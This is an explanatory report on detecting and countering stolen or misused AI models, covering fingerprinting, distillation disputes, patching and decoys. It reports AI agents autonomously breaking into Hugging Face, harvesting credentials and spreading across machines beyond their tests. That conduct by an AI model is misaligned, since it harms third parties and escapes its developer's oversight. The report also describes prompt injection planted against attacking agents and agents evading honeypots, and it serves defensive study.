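The users' comparisons had made the leak plausible, and Mensch's statement confirmed it. No published forensic test contributed. A company with more to lose, or one that didn't know whether a customer or a spy was responsible, might have stayed silent for much longer.

The other dispute concerned Pangu Pro MoE, whose weights Huawei published at the end of June 2025. Within days a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that the model was derived from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Alibaba had published that model's weights, so using them would not have been theft, but it would have contradicted Huawei's claim to have developed Pangu itself.

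HonestAGI's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, measured how widely the weights in each attention layer were spread, from a model's first layer to its last. The resulting curves for Huawei's Pangu and another company's model had a correlation of 0.927. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab promptly denied that it had built Pangu by further training another company's model, and said it had followed the licences of the open-source code it used.

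The high correlation is hard to interpret. It compares only a few short curves computed from billions of weights, and models with similar designs might have similar curves without any copying. Judging a score of 0.927 requires knowing how often unrelated models score as high. Both models' weights were public, so anyone could have tried a stronger comparison. The fingerprint calculation had taken only days, but no neutral body is known to have given a ruling that both sides accepted.

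False alarms become a serious problem when an owner searches widely. If a test wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models, a search through 100,000 downloadable models will produce about 1,000 false alarms. *AttnDiff* (2026), which proposes another fingerprint, warns that such mistakes could lead to unjustified legal claims against honest developers, and recommends human review as well as technical tests. A sensible procedure might be to search with a quick test, then run a slower, independent one on the few models the owner intends to act on.

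### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Responders to an attack usually can't query the model that carried it out. The best-documented example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents. The models ran on OpenAI's machines throughout, so their weights were not stolen.

The agents got in through the system that processes datasets for display on Hugging Face's site. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a malicious dataset made one of its machines run the attackers' code. The agents then collected passwords and keys and spread to several groups of machines over a weekend. Hugging Face's AI software, which sorts real warnings from everyday noise, raised the alarm.

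The responders had far more activity to examine than a human intruder would normally leave. According to the company's timeline, quoted at length by the security writer Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, they eventually recovered about 17,600 actions from between 9 and 13 July, or nearly three a minute, day and night. An analyst who spent one minute on each would have needed about 37 eight-hour days.

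Much of the evidence came from outside Hugging Face. The agents had taken over a program on another company's cloud service and used it as a base for the attack. While stopping the intrusion, the responders retrieved some of the agents' logs from that base. They matched the commands in these logs with records from their own machines. Without the logs, they would have had to work mostly from the effects of the attack.

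The responders first gave the material to leading hosted models, but safety filters blocked the work because the material contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen passwords from leaving the company. The model helped decode instructions that the attackers had encrypted and split into pieces, trace which credentials they had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. The estimate is not based on a measured comparison, but it is believable given the volume of logs.

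Faster analysis still left some of the evidence unreliable. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, says in an article for the security training organisation SANS that the logs were full of the agents' monologues and of test code that looked like real hidden-access tools. The responders couldn't tell the test code from real tools, so they rebuilt about a third of the infrastructure from clean copies. Defenders may be able to make their systems safe even if they can't establish exactly what happened.

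### What the traces revealed about the model

On 16 July, three days after the last recorded action, Hugging Face said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, probably using software built for security research. It did not know which model was involved, or whether the attackers had tricked a hosted model or were running an open-weight one.

Recognising an AI agent is much easier than recognising a particular model. The post-mortem from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists signs such as many actions running in parallel, repeated actions and invented details in the logs, but many different models could leave these traces. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, suspected a frontier laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Its AI Models Were Behind Autonomous Cyberattack On Hugging Face* (2026). He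 was right, but sophistication is a rough guide, because a stolen frontier model run by a criminal would have looked just as sophisticated.

OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, using evidence that had little to do with the models' behaviour. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research network led its staff to an outside account where the agents had been storing files, including Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. OpenAI reports that Hugging Face's investigation had also found the same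 outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

Even a company with complete records of its own models can fail to recognise what they are doing. OpenAI had missed earlier signs. On 27 June its responders linked suspicious network scanning to the same kind of cyber test, but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, OpenAI fixed some flaws and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day.

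Credentials and server names show who controls the computers used in an attack. In this case, the company that controlled them had also trained the models. After a weights theft, this evidence would lead investigators to the thief's rented machines, and the original developer might have no record of the attack. Schneier thinks the incident would have caused an international crisis if the model had been Chinese. If a thief attacks with a stolen model, investigators who manage to identify the model could easily blame the company or country that made it.

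To identify a stolen model from an attack, responders would probably need to find text that the model wrote. They could send it to developers, who would check which of their models was most likely to have produced it. Hugging Face recovered such text, but OpenAI's account of how it made the connection doesn't mention this kind of test. The method would be less reliable than LLMmap, because responders can't choose the questions the model answers.

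If nobody notices a theft until the thief uses the model, the thief's set-up time no longer reduces the exposure window. Suppose the thief attacks as soon as the model is ready and the owner recognises the model 11 days later. That is the time between the first action in Hugging Face's reconstruction and OpenAI's discovery. Adding the earlier example's 81 days for characterisation, building and roll-out gives a window of 92 days. The 11-day figure may be optimistic, since OpenAI had its own alert and logs to work from.

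OpenAI could also shut down the models involved, a remedy that the owner of stolen weights would lack. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down everything using the family of research models that did most of the damage. Six days later, it found another checkpoint from the same family still in use and shut it down too.

### Why distillation leaves no matching weights

A distilled model learns from another model's answers but has its own weights, so HuRef would find no shared weights. It may also start from a different random state and have a different number of layers. Comparisons of internal signals might detect some resemblance, and AttnDiff includes distilled models among its test cases, but a resemblance is harder to interpret when nobody copied the weights. Planted triggers carry over only if the triggered answers end up in the new model's training data.

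Similar habits are weak evidence too. The internet contains a lot of text written by Claude and ChatGPT, so a new model may pick up their phrases even if nobody deliberately distilled either model. The most useful evidence is usually in the records of the company whose model may have been distilled.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) relies on such records. In February 2026 the company accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, the activity stood out because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent near-identical requests, all aimed at the same narrow ability. The volume alone, an average of about 670 exchanges per account, might not look strange for a busy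 customer.

Anthropic says it linked the accounts to the companies with high confidence, using network addresses, payment and timing patterns, and other details attached to the requests. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of that version's release.

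These details make the accusation fairly specific, but Anthropic describes the evidence without publishing the logs, so outsiders can't check it. The company also competes with the firms it accuses and uses the same post to argue for limits on chip exports to China.

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The document names the same three companies as well as Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, the developer of GLM-5.2. It says they extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It also says Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

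The agencies' support adds credibility, but at least one part of the advisory is confusing. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The list may include material for later versions of V3, or the dates may be wrong. Either way, the list does not reliably show which models were used to train which.

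Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend looking for accounts that run around the clock or reach their maximum usage as soon as someone opens them. The agencies also suggest quietly giving suspected distillers less useful answers. This may work only for a while, since they say the Chinese companies already check the quality of the answers for signs of this.

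None of the six companies immediately responded to Bloomberg, according to *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026). Moonshot declined to comment to the news agency AFP, whose report appears in The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

China's Ministry of Commerce answered more fully. It called the accusations baseless, described distillation as a normal, neutral technique, and said that American developers had also used it on Chinese models. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) reproduces the statement in translation. The ministry is right that distillation is common, as Anthropic also says, but that doesn't answer the more serious charge that the companies used false accounts and resellers to get around restrictions.

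Even proof that a model was distilled from another gives defenders little information about what it can do. The original's test results don't carry over to the new model, which may lack some of the original's abilities and may have become better at others through further training. The new model may also have learned from several models. The agencies say that MiniMax used both Claude and Gemini models for its M2. Whatever Kimi K3 learned from Fable 5, it still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in the official cyber tests of July 2026.

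Defenders also need to test a distilled model's refusals afresh, because Anthropic thinks such models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Detecting a distillation campaign early gives defenders time to prepare, but they can't measure the new model until somebody has trained it and they have access to it.

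## Patching, detecting and blocking

Once defenders know which model a thief has and roughly what it can do, they still have to protect the systems the thief might attack. They have four kinds of countermeasure. In the exposure-window formula, B is the time it takes to build these and R is the time it takes to roll them out.

| Countermeasure | How it works | Time to build | Time to roll out | How it fails |
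|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Removes a weakness that the model can exploit | Days to months per flaw | Weeks to months | Nobody installs it, or the model finds another weakness |
| Detection rule | Raises an alarm at signs typical of the attacker | Hours to days | Hours to days where security products update themselves | The thief changes the signs, or nobody acts on the alarm |
| Takedown or refusal of service | Removes public copies, or denies the thief machines to run the model | Hours to days | About a day at a cooperative company | Private copies and private machines |
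| Disrupting input | Misleads the attacking model with text planted in a defended system | Hours to days, given the weights | System by system | The model ignores it, or the thief retrains the model |

These times are rough estimates where the cases below give no dates. Patches, detection rules and disrupting inputs help only against attacks on computers. If a thief wants the model's help with a biological weapon, taking down copies and refusing service may be the only measures in the table that apply.

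### EternalBlue: patched in March, used in May

The clearest evidence on patching comes from EternalBlue, a hacking tool stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). It exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network, which let an attacker run programs on a vulnerable machine by sending it specially crafted messages. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained EternalBlue and other NSA tools, and publicly listed them in January 2017.

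Microsoft fixed the flaw on 14 March with a security update, *MS17-010* (2017). Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017) noted that Microsoft usually thanks the people who report flaws but named nobody for this one, and that the January list should have warned the NSA of a possible release. If the NSA did alert Microsoft, it acted as the owner of a stolen model should, by telling the company that could build the countermeasure before the stolen material became public.

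The Shadow Brokers published the tools on 14 April, according to CISA's *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017). Microsoft's *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017), published the same day, covers 12 exploits. Updates had already fixed nine of them, some years earlier, and the other three did not work on any supported version of the software. B was therefore over before the leak for anyone with up-to-date software.

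WannaCry appeared on 12 May, 28 days after the leak and 59 days after the patch. It was ransomware, which locks a computer's files and demands payment, and it used EternalBlue to spread between computers. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reports that it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital and other trusts in the National Health Service (NHS), which cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments.

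NHS Digital, the NHS's technology body, sent critical alerts in March and April telling organisations to install the patch, but the Department of Health had no formal way of checking whether they had. Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so the patch was available for them. Only a minority ran the obsolete Windows XP, for which Microsoft released a fix after the attack, as Trend Micro notes. NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts before the attack and none had passed, but it could not order them to fix anything.

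In the formula, B ends when a countermeasure can be downloaded, and R ends when somebody has installed it on a system, which is when it starts to protect that system. The running example allows 60 days for roll-out. An organisation that took all 60 days to install the March patch would have finished on 13 May, a day too late.

The National Audit Office also found that better management of internet-facing firewalls would have protected even unpatched organisations from WannaCry. General protection like this is especially useful against a stolen model, because defenders can put it in place before they know which flaws the model will find. WannaCry stopped locking devices on the evening of 12 May, when a security researcher activated a kill switch its makers had left in the program, but defenders can't count on a thief leaving one in a stolen model.

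### How long patching takes now

The American telecoms company Verizon publishes an annual study of data breaches. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that the 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. In that period, attackers got into networks by exploiting software flaws more often than by using stolen passwords, for the first time in the study's 19-year history. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* reports that attackers got in this way in 31% of breaches.

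The median time for full patching rose from 32 days to 43, according to SecurityWeek. Organisations patched only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited flaws, down from 38% the year before. The 43-day median presumably covers only the flaws that organisations finished patching. Using 43 days for R instead of 60 shortens the example's exposure window from 101 days to 84, but the window stays open indefinitely for flaws that organisations never patch.

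Attackers can be much faster. ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) summarises Verizon as finding that they can now compromise systems within hours, where they once needed months. This suggests that an organisation on the median 43-day schedule is exposed for about six weeks to anyone who moves quickly. The typical gap can't be calculated from these figures, because the attackers' figure describes what they can do and isn't a median.

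AI may not be the main cause so far. Verizon's researchers blame AI-assisted attacks less than organisations' failure to keep up with patching, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, though they expect new models to make the problem worse. Their data end in October 2025, before the release of Claude Mythos and the other models that did best on the 2026 cyber tests.

A thief whose model is good at turning known flaws into working attacks can take advantage of slow patching without discovering anything new. When a software maker publishes a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions to locate the flaw. They then have to turn it into a working attack, as Kimi K3 had to do in ExploitBench.

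The people who build patches are also short of time. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes how reported flaws have surged while the capacity to fix them has barely grown. The median organisation in Verizon's data faced roughly 50% more critical flaws than a year earlier. Backlogs led cURL, a widely used data-transfer program, and the Internet Bug Bounty to close schemes that paid people to report flaws. Emergency patches after a model theft would add to these backlogs.

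### FireEye: detection rules on the day of disclosure

Detection rules can reach users much faster than patches. On 8 December 2020 the security company FireEye (2020) announced that a state-sponsored attacker had stolen its red-team tools, the programs its staff used to imitate hackers when testing customers' defences. With the announcement, it published hundreds of countermeasures, mostly rules for free security programs such as Yara, which searches files for telltale patterns, and Snort, which does the same for network traffic.

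FireEye had already built the rules into its own products and shared them with partners, including the US Department of Homeland Security. Its online collection also listed 16 known flaws to patch, according to Palo Alto Networks. The next day Snort (2020) listed which of those flaws its existing rules covered and added several new rules.

The speed was possible because FireEye owned the tools, so it knew exactly what the thief had, and because they contained no zero-days, which are exploits for flaws still unknown to the software's maker. According to a *New York Times* article quoted by Schneier (2020) in *FireEye Hacked*, the NSA's stolen tools were more useful because the American government builds purpose-made weapons, while FireEye based its tools largely on malware it had seen others use. Attacks with the NSA's tools cost more than $10 billion, according to the same article.

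FireEye's notes, copied in the forum post *FireEye Red Team Tool Countermeasures (rules for a Snort)*, divide the rules into "production" rules, which need little adjustment, and "supplemental" rules, which each organisation has to tune to its own network. Two days after the announcement, Bambenek (2020), in *Writing Yara Rules for Fun and Profit*, warned that some rules would work only briefly. For example, a rule might look for a name that the programmer left in the file, which a thief who reads the published rule can change.

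If a detection rule reached the systems that need it in 5 days instead of 60, the running example's window would shrink from 101 days to 46. But a rule only raises an alarm, and somebody still has to stop the attack. The effect of FireEye's rules is also hard to judge, because the company had not seen anyone use the stolen tools when it made the announcement, and the thief may never have intended to use them.

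### Why a fixed list cannot cover a model

EternalBlue exploited one flaw, and FireEye could list the 16 that mattered most for its tools. Such tools lose much of their value once everyone has installed the fixes. A general model, by contrast, can find unknown flaws in software it has never seen and write exploits for them. Patching the flaws it has already found doesn't protect defenders from the ones it finds later, so no finite set of patches and rules can block every attack it makes possible.

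Defenders with a copy of the stolen model can run it against their own software, fix the flaws it finds, and run it again to check the fixes. Companies did something similar, without any theft, in Project Glasswing, when Anthropic gave them access to Mythos for defensive work. After a theft, the owner still has the weights, so it can start this work on the day it learns of the loss.

The defenders' copy won't find exactly the same flaws as the thief's, though, because a model's results vary from run to run. Suppose a program has N flaws, and each run of the model has a chance p of finding any particular one. The defenders make k runs and patch everything they find, and the thief makes m runs. The number of flaws that the thief can expect to find and the defenders to have missed is

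N · (1 − p)^k · [1 − (1 − p)^m]

The first bracket is the chance that the defenders miss a flaw in all their runs, and the second is the chance that the thief finds it at least once. With 100 flaws, a 1% chance of finding each flaw per run, and 44 runs on each side, the thief can expect to find about 23 flaws that the defenders missed. If the defenders make 440 runs, that number falls to 0.4.

These figures are invented, and the calculation flatters the defenders. It assumes that they install every patch before the thief attacks and that the thief has not improved the model. The thief can also concentrate on one program, while the defenders have to search everything they use. Still, the owner of a frontier model may well have ten times as many chips as a criminal group, though probably not ten times as many as a powerful government.

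### Detecting the model by its behaviour

Rules that look for particular files or flaws will miss an attack the model has just invented, but the model may still behave in a recognisable way. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) uses honeypots, decoy systems that no legitimate user needs, to draw that behaviour out.

One of their decoys appears to hold the keys to equipment at several electrical substations. An agent that wants them first has to state which model it runs on, as if this were part of the normal connection procedure. It must then write a record explaining the change it plans to make. The program compares the writing with samples from known models and picks the model m with the highest value of

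cos(f − μ, T_m − μ)

Here f holds the counts of short character or word sequences in the agent's text, T_m holds the same counts for samples from model m, and μ is a central pattern. Subtracting μ from f and T_m leaves what is distinctive about each, and the cosine is highest when both differ from μ in the same way. The decoy also tests the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, for instance by delaying a reply to see when the agent gives up.

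The system named the right model out of 15 candidates in 90% to 92% of cases by combining the agents' own statements with their writing. Random guesses would have been right about 7% of the time. It also identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92% of runs. When the researchers told six of the models to give a false name, the models' writing still helped to identify them.

As with LLMmap, only the owner can supply samples from an unreleased model. It would run its own copy against the decoys and record the output. Within a day or so it could probably produce far more samples than investigators would collect from real attacks. A thief who fine-tunes the model may change its style, so the owner should also record samples from some fine-tuned versions.

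Agents can also learn to avoid decoys. *Say Shibboleth* cites an attacking agent called Rouxii, which identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions included clues for spotting them, and in 19% when they did not. A thief can add such clues to the prompt in minutes.

Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, measured how much a trap adds once defenders have fixed the underlying weakness. He built a small records service with a page that leaked a real key, and had a model with 4 billion parameters try to steal the records. The model succeeded in all 20 sessions with the page in place and failed in all 20 once it was removed. When he replaced the real key with a fake one that set off an alarm, the model also failed every time, and the system identified and blocked it in 19 of the 20 sessions.

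The prevention therefore came entirely from removing the leak, and the trap added an alarm. In a separate test on Google's cloud, the defences refused the attacker's request within about a third of a second of its logging in to a decoy. But in another test, a slightly larger model ignored every decoy placed beside the real leak and took the real key in six requests. Ghifiardi concludes that a trap has to be placed where the attacker must look.

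A legitimate AI agent also lost its access when it found and used the fake key, even though its instructions already contained the correct one. As companies give more routine work to agents, the use of a fake key will be weaker evidence of an attack, and a temporary block is safer than a permanent one. Ghifiardi used small models and a single target, and 20 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 16%.

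### Inputs that derail an attacking model

An AI agent reads whatever its target sends back, and sometimes obeys instructions hidden in that text. Hiding such instructions is called prompt injection, and attackers normally use it against other people's AI assistants. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a system that uses prompt injection against attacking agents.

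Mantis runs decoys, such as a file server that lets anyone log in, next to an organisation's real services. When an agent breaks into a decoy, the reply includes a message that the model can read but a person can't see on screen. The message contains congratulations on almost succeeding and a command to finish the job. This worked better than the classic instruction to ignore all previous instructions, apparently because it fitted what the agent was already trying to do.

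The command can make the agent open a connection that gives the defender control of the attacker's machine, or send the agent into an endless tree of fake folders with names like "credentials_dump". The folders waste the attacker's time and computing power. Taking over the attacker's machine may be illegal, as Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge, and the machine may belong to another victim.

The researchers tested Mantis on three attacking agents that used GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The targets were three practice machines rated "very easy". Easy targets are a hard test for the defence because an agent may break in before it notices the decoy. The agents succeeded in about 89% of attempts without Mantis and less than 3% with it. The defence worked as intended in about 95% of attempts.

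Newer models seem to be harder to fool. In *AgentSnare* (July 2026), Wang, Zhao and colleagues tried 13 fixed lures, including planted instructions and misleading files, on six recent models. On average, the lures affected less than a fifth of an agent's 20 steps. This measure differs from the one used for Mantis, since a single step can be enough to hijack an agent, but the researchers also saw advanced agents recognise fixed lures and return to the real target.

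AgentSnare invents new fake files and passwords as the agent explores, and keeps a record of them so that they stay consistent. In tests with four attacking models and 15 web applications, the decoys absorbed about half of the agents' actions, and no agent broke into a real application in three attempts. *AgentTrap* (2026) also adapts its false replies to what the agent does, and its developers tested it on eight attacking agents. Pasquini has also moved away from planted instructions. *Say Shibboleth*, which he co-wrote, says this is partly because developers increasingly train models and build harnesses to resist such instructions.

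Defenders who have the stolen model's weights can search for stronger inputs than a person would think of. If the planted text has 20 tokens and the model's vocabulary has 128,000, there are about 2.6 million ways to change a single token. A backward pass through the model, the same kind of calculation used in training, can estimate how much more likely each change would make the model to follow the instruction. The defenders try the most promising changes, keep the best and repeat. Outsiders who can only send prompts to a model have to do this largely by trial and error.

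The resulting text may look like gibberish, and it is tailored to one particular set of weights, so it may stop working if the thief fine-tunes the model, even for another purpose. A thief who knows about the method can also collect examples of planted instructions and train the model to ignore them. Pasquini and colleagues say their defence depends largely on whether attackers can modify their model to avoid it. Their tests don't show how easy that would be, because they used hosted models whose weights they couldn't change. Some planted fingerprints have disappeared after ordinary fine-tuning, which suggests that this defence may be easy to remove too.

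One advantage for defenders is that a stolen copy misses the training that a developer keeps giving its hosted model to resist injected instructions. The thief would have to do that training instead, and some thieves will lack the skill or the chips. But an input only works if the attacking model reads it, so every use risks revealing it to the thief. Defenders who install the same text on a million machines should expect a thief to find it within days. It might last longer if they used it only on a few especially important networks and varied the wording.

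### Taking down copies: the LLaMA leak

Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, to approved researchers on 24 February 2023. A week later, someone posted a link to the whole package on the forum 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others, so Meta could not stop the spread by asking one website to delete the file.

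By 4 March a user had finished the download and was running the smallest version, with 7 billion parameters, in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory. gHacks' *Brace for impact* reproduces his post. For him, A was at most a day or two, and he seems to have needed only a good graphics card.

Meta asked for copies to be taken down, as Vice reported soon after the leak. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face staff member osanseviero posted a notice that Meta had requested the removal of a page, and invited both sides to discuss it. A user replied that the link to the discussion was already dead.

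On 20 March, 17 days after the leak, Meta's lawyers sent GitHub, the largest site for sharing software, a takedown notice for a program that helped people download the weights. GitHub (2023) published the notice the next day and applied it to the program and all its copies, a network of 403 repositories. However, the weights were still circulating through BitTorrent.

People had also begun to improve the model before that letter. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, which ran LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. On 13 March researchers at Stanford announced Alpaca, a version they had fine-tuned for less than $600 to follow instructions. Another group followed with its own version, Vicuna, on 30 March. These projects show how little time and money it took to modify the model, though they aren't evidence of what thieves did with the leak, because academics could apply to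 Meta for the weights.

An earlier takedown letter would hardly have helped, since people were running the leaked model within a day or so. The takedowns may have discouraged law-abiding companies from building products on the model, and they made the weights a little harder to find. Neither effect would hinder someone who wanted to use the model for an attack. In July 2023 Meta published the weights of the leaked model's successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

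Refusing to rent computers to a thief could work better for a model too large for one machine. Dozens of connected chips are hard to hide, and a cloud company can close an account in minutes, but it first has to recognise the thief. The company can see how many chips a customer rents, but it may not know which model runs on them, and a thief can rename, compress or encrypt the files. There seems to be no public case of a cloud company cutting off a thief running stolen weights.

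The owner could help cloud companies identify the stolen model by giving them a fingerprint of it, its approximate size and any known details of the thief's accounts. The companies would need a legal basis for inspecting customers' files, and the owner would have to tell many outsiders about the theft. Even then, the companies' refusal to run the model would not affect a government with its own data centre or anyone whose stolen model fits on a graphics card.

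## Giving defenders an equal or better model

Matching means giving defenders a model at least as good as the thief's. Besides trying to block the thief, the owner can give defenders access to the stolen model itself or to a stronger, unreleased successor.

### When an equal model is enough

An equal model helps defenders most when they search their own code, because they have the source code, which attackers often lack, and can look for flaws before they ship a new version. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update dated 22 May, reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox 150 browser while testing Claude Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

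Giving defenders a better model leaves the thief fewer flaws to exploit. In the previous section's example, with 100 flaws and 44 runs on each side, the thief could expect to find about 23 flaws that the defenders had missed. If the defenders had a successor model that raised their chance of finding each flaw from 1% to 3% per run, that number would fall to about 9. Tripling the defenders' runs with the equal model would do almost as well, so an owner that hesitates to share its strongest model can partly compensate by providing more computing power.

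Giving defenders a matching model is less effective when they have to protect a whole network, because an attacker needs only one weakness. If a network has 100 exploitable weaknesses and the defenders have a 99% chance of fixing each one, the chance that they fix them all is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Many of the weaknesses will also be in software that the organisation bought and can't change.

Biology has no equivalent of a software patch. An equally good model might help to design a vaccine, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to the public. It would be better to prepare in the ways Toner suggests in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring for outbreaks. Most of these measures take far longer to put in place than the few weeks a thief might need to set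 up a model.

### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is the best-documented attempt to give defenders a powerful model first. Nobody is known to have stolen the weights of that model, Mythos Preview, so Anthropic could choose when to give defenders access, which it could not do after a theft.

Anthropic launched the project on 7 April 2026. Its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the launch.

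On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*.

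By 22 May the first partners and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. The May update gives no total for how many of these the partners had fixed. Anthropic scanned open-source software itself. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 vulnerabilities reported to 281 projects as of 22 May, of which 97, or 6%, had been patched. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 projects, which had patched 629, or 12%.

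The backlog of unpatched reports therefore grew from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Maintainers fixed just over three flaws a day between the two dates. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

That calculation probably makes the problem look worse than it is. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside check, so some are false alarms, and Anthropic may miss patches that maintainers release without announcing them. The two dates are also hard to compare exactly. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company later found many duplicates and stopped counting them, which made some of November's totals lower than October's. However, "patched" means only that the maintainers have released a fix, which users still have to install.

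Anthropic blames the slow pace on the human work of checking reports and designing fixes. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked it to send reports more slowly. High- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average, the same as the 14 days the running example allows for building countermeasures. But only 75 of the 530 such flaws Anthropic had reported by May had been patched, so the average presumably leaves out the slow ones.

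Organisations that own their code can patch it much faster. Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with the weaker Claude Opus 4.7. Sending a fix with each flaw report also seems to help. Trail of Bits, a security company that does this for open-source projects, counted 466 accepted fixes from 2,036 reports, or 23%, although it may have worked on easier flaws or more responsive projects.

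Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, questioned Anthropic's figures, complaining that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without details. Anthropic does publish a cryptographic hash of each finding so that anyone can later check that it didn't alter the details, but nobody can learn anything about the flaw from the hash.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Glasswing's records after almost five months. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patches, but its detailed ledger listed only 202. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity works for a company that sells vulnerability data, but anyone can check these figures. After a theft, exaggerated ratings would waste the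 time of the people who write patches, and experience with Glasswing suggests that their time is already the scarcest resource.

### How long the head start lasted

A comparable model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, was available to developers from 23 April, according to Epoch AI, 16 days after Anthropic announced Glasswing. AISI counted GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. Mythos Preview still had an edge, though. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that its latest version was the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 also ran on OpenAI's servers, where the company could block dangerous requests.

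Open-weight models took longer. Kimi K3 appeared 100 days after the Glasswing announcement. UK AISI and CAISI report that four publicly released closed models had completed the simulated company network by the time Kimi K3 had its one success on it. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar sequence on another test of long attacks. Every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025, closed models first succeeded in early 2026, and Kimi K3 followed. The best closed models still succeeded far more reliably than Kimi K3 on both tests.

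Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models in Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Attackers would get unrestricted use of these models only if a company published the weights, failed to add good safeguards or had a copy stolen.

### Toner's adaptation buffer

Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time before a dangerous capability becomes widely available. Defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can use that time to prepare. She argues that any given level of ability gets cheaper to reach. The best model may need an enormous data centre at first, but a couple of years later a gaming chip is often enough for the same performance. Keeping that ability away from everyone dangerous therefore requires increasingly intrusive controls, which work less and less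 well. She would rather use the delay to make society harder to attack.

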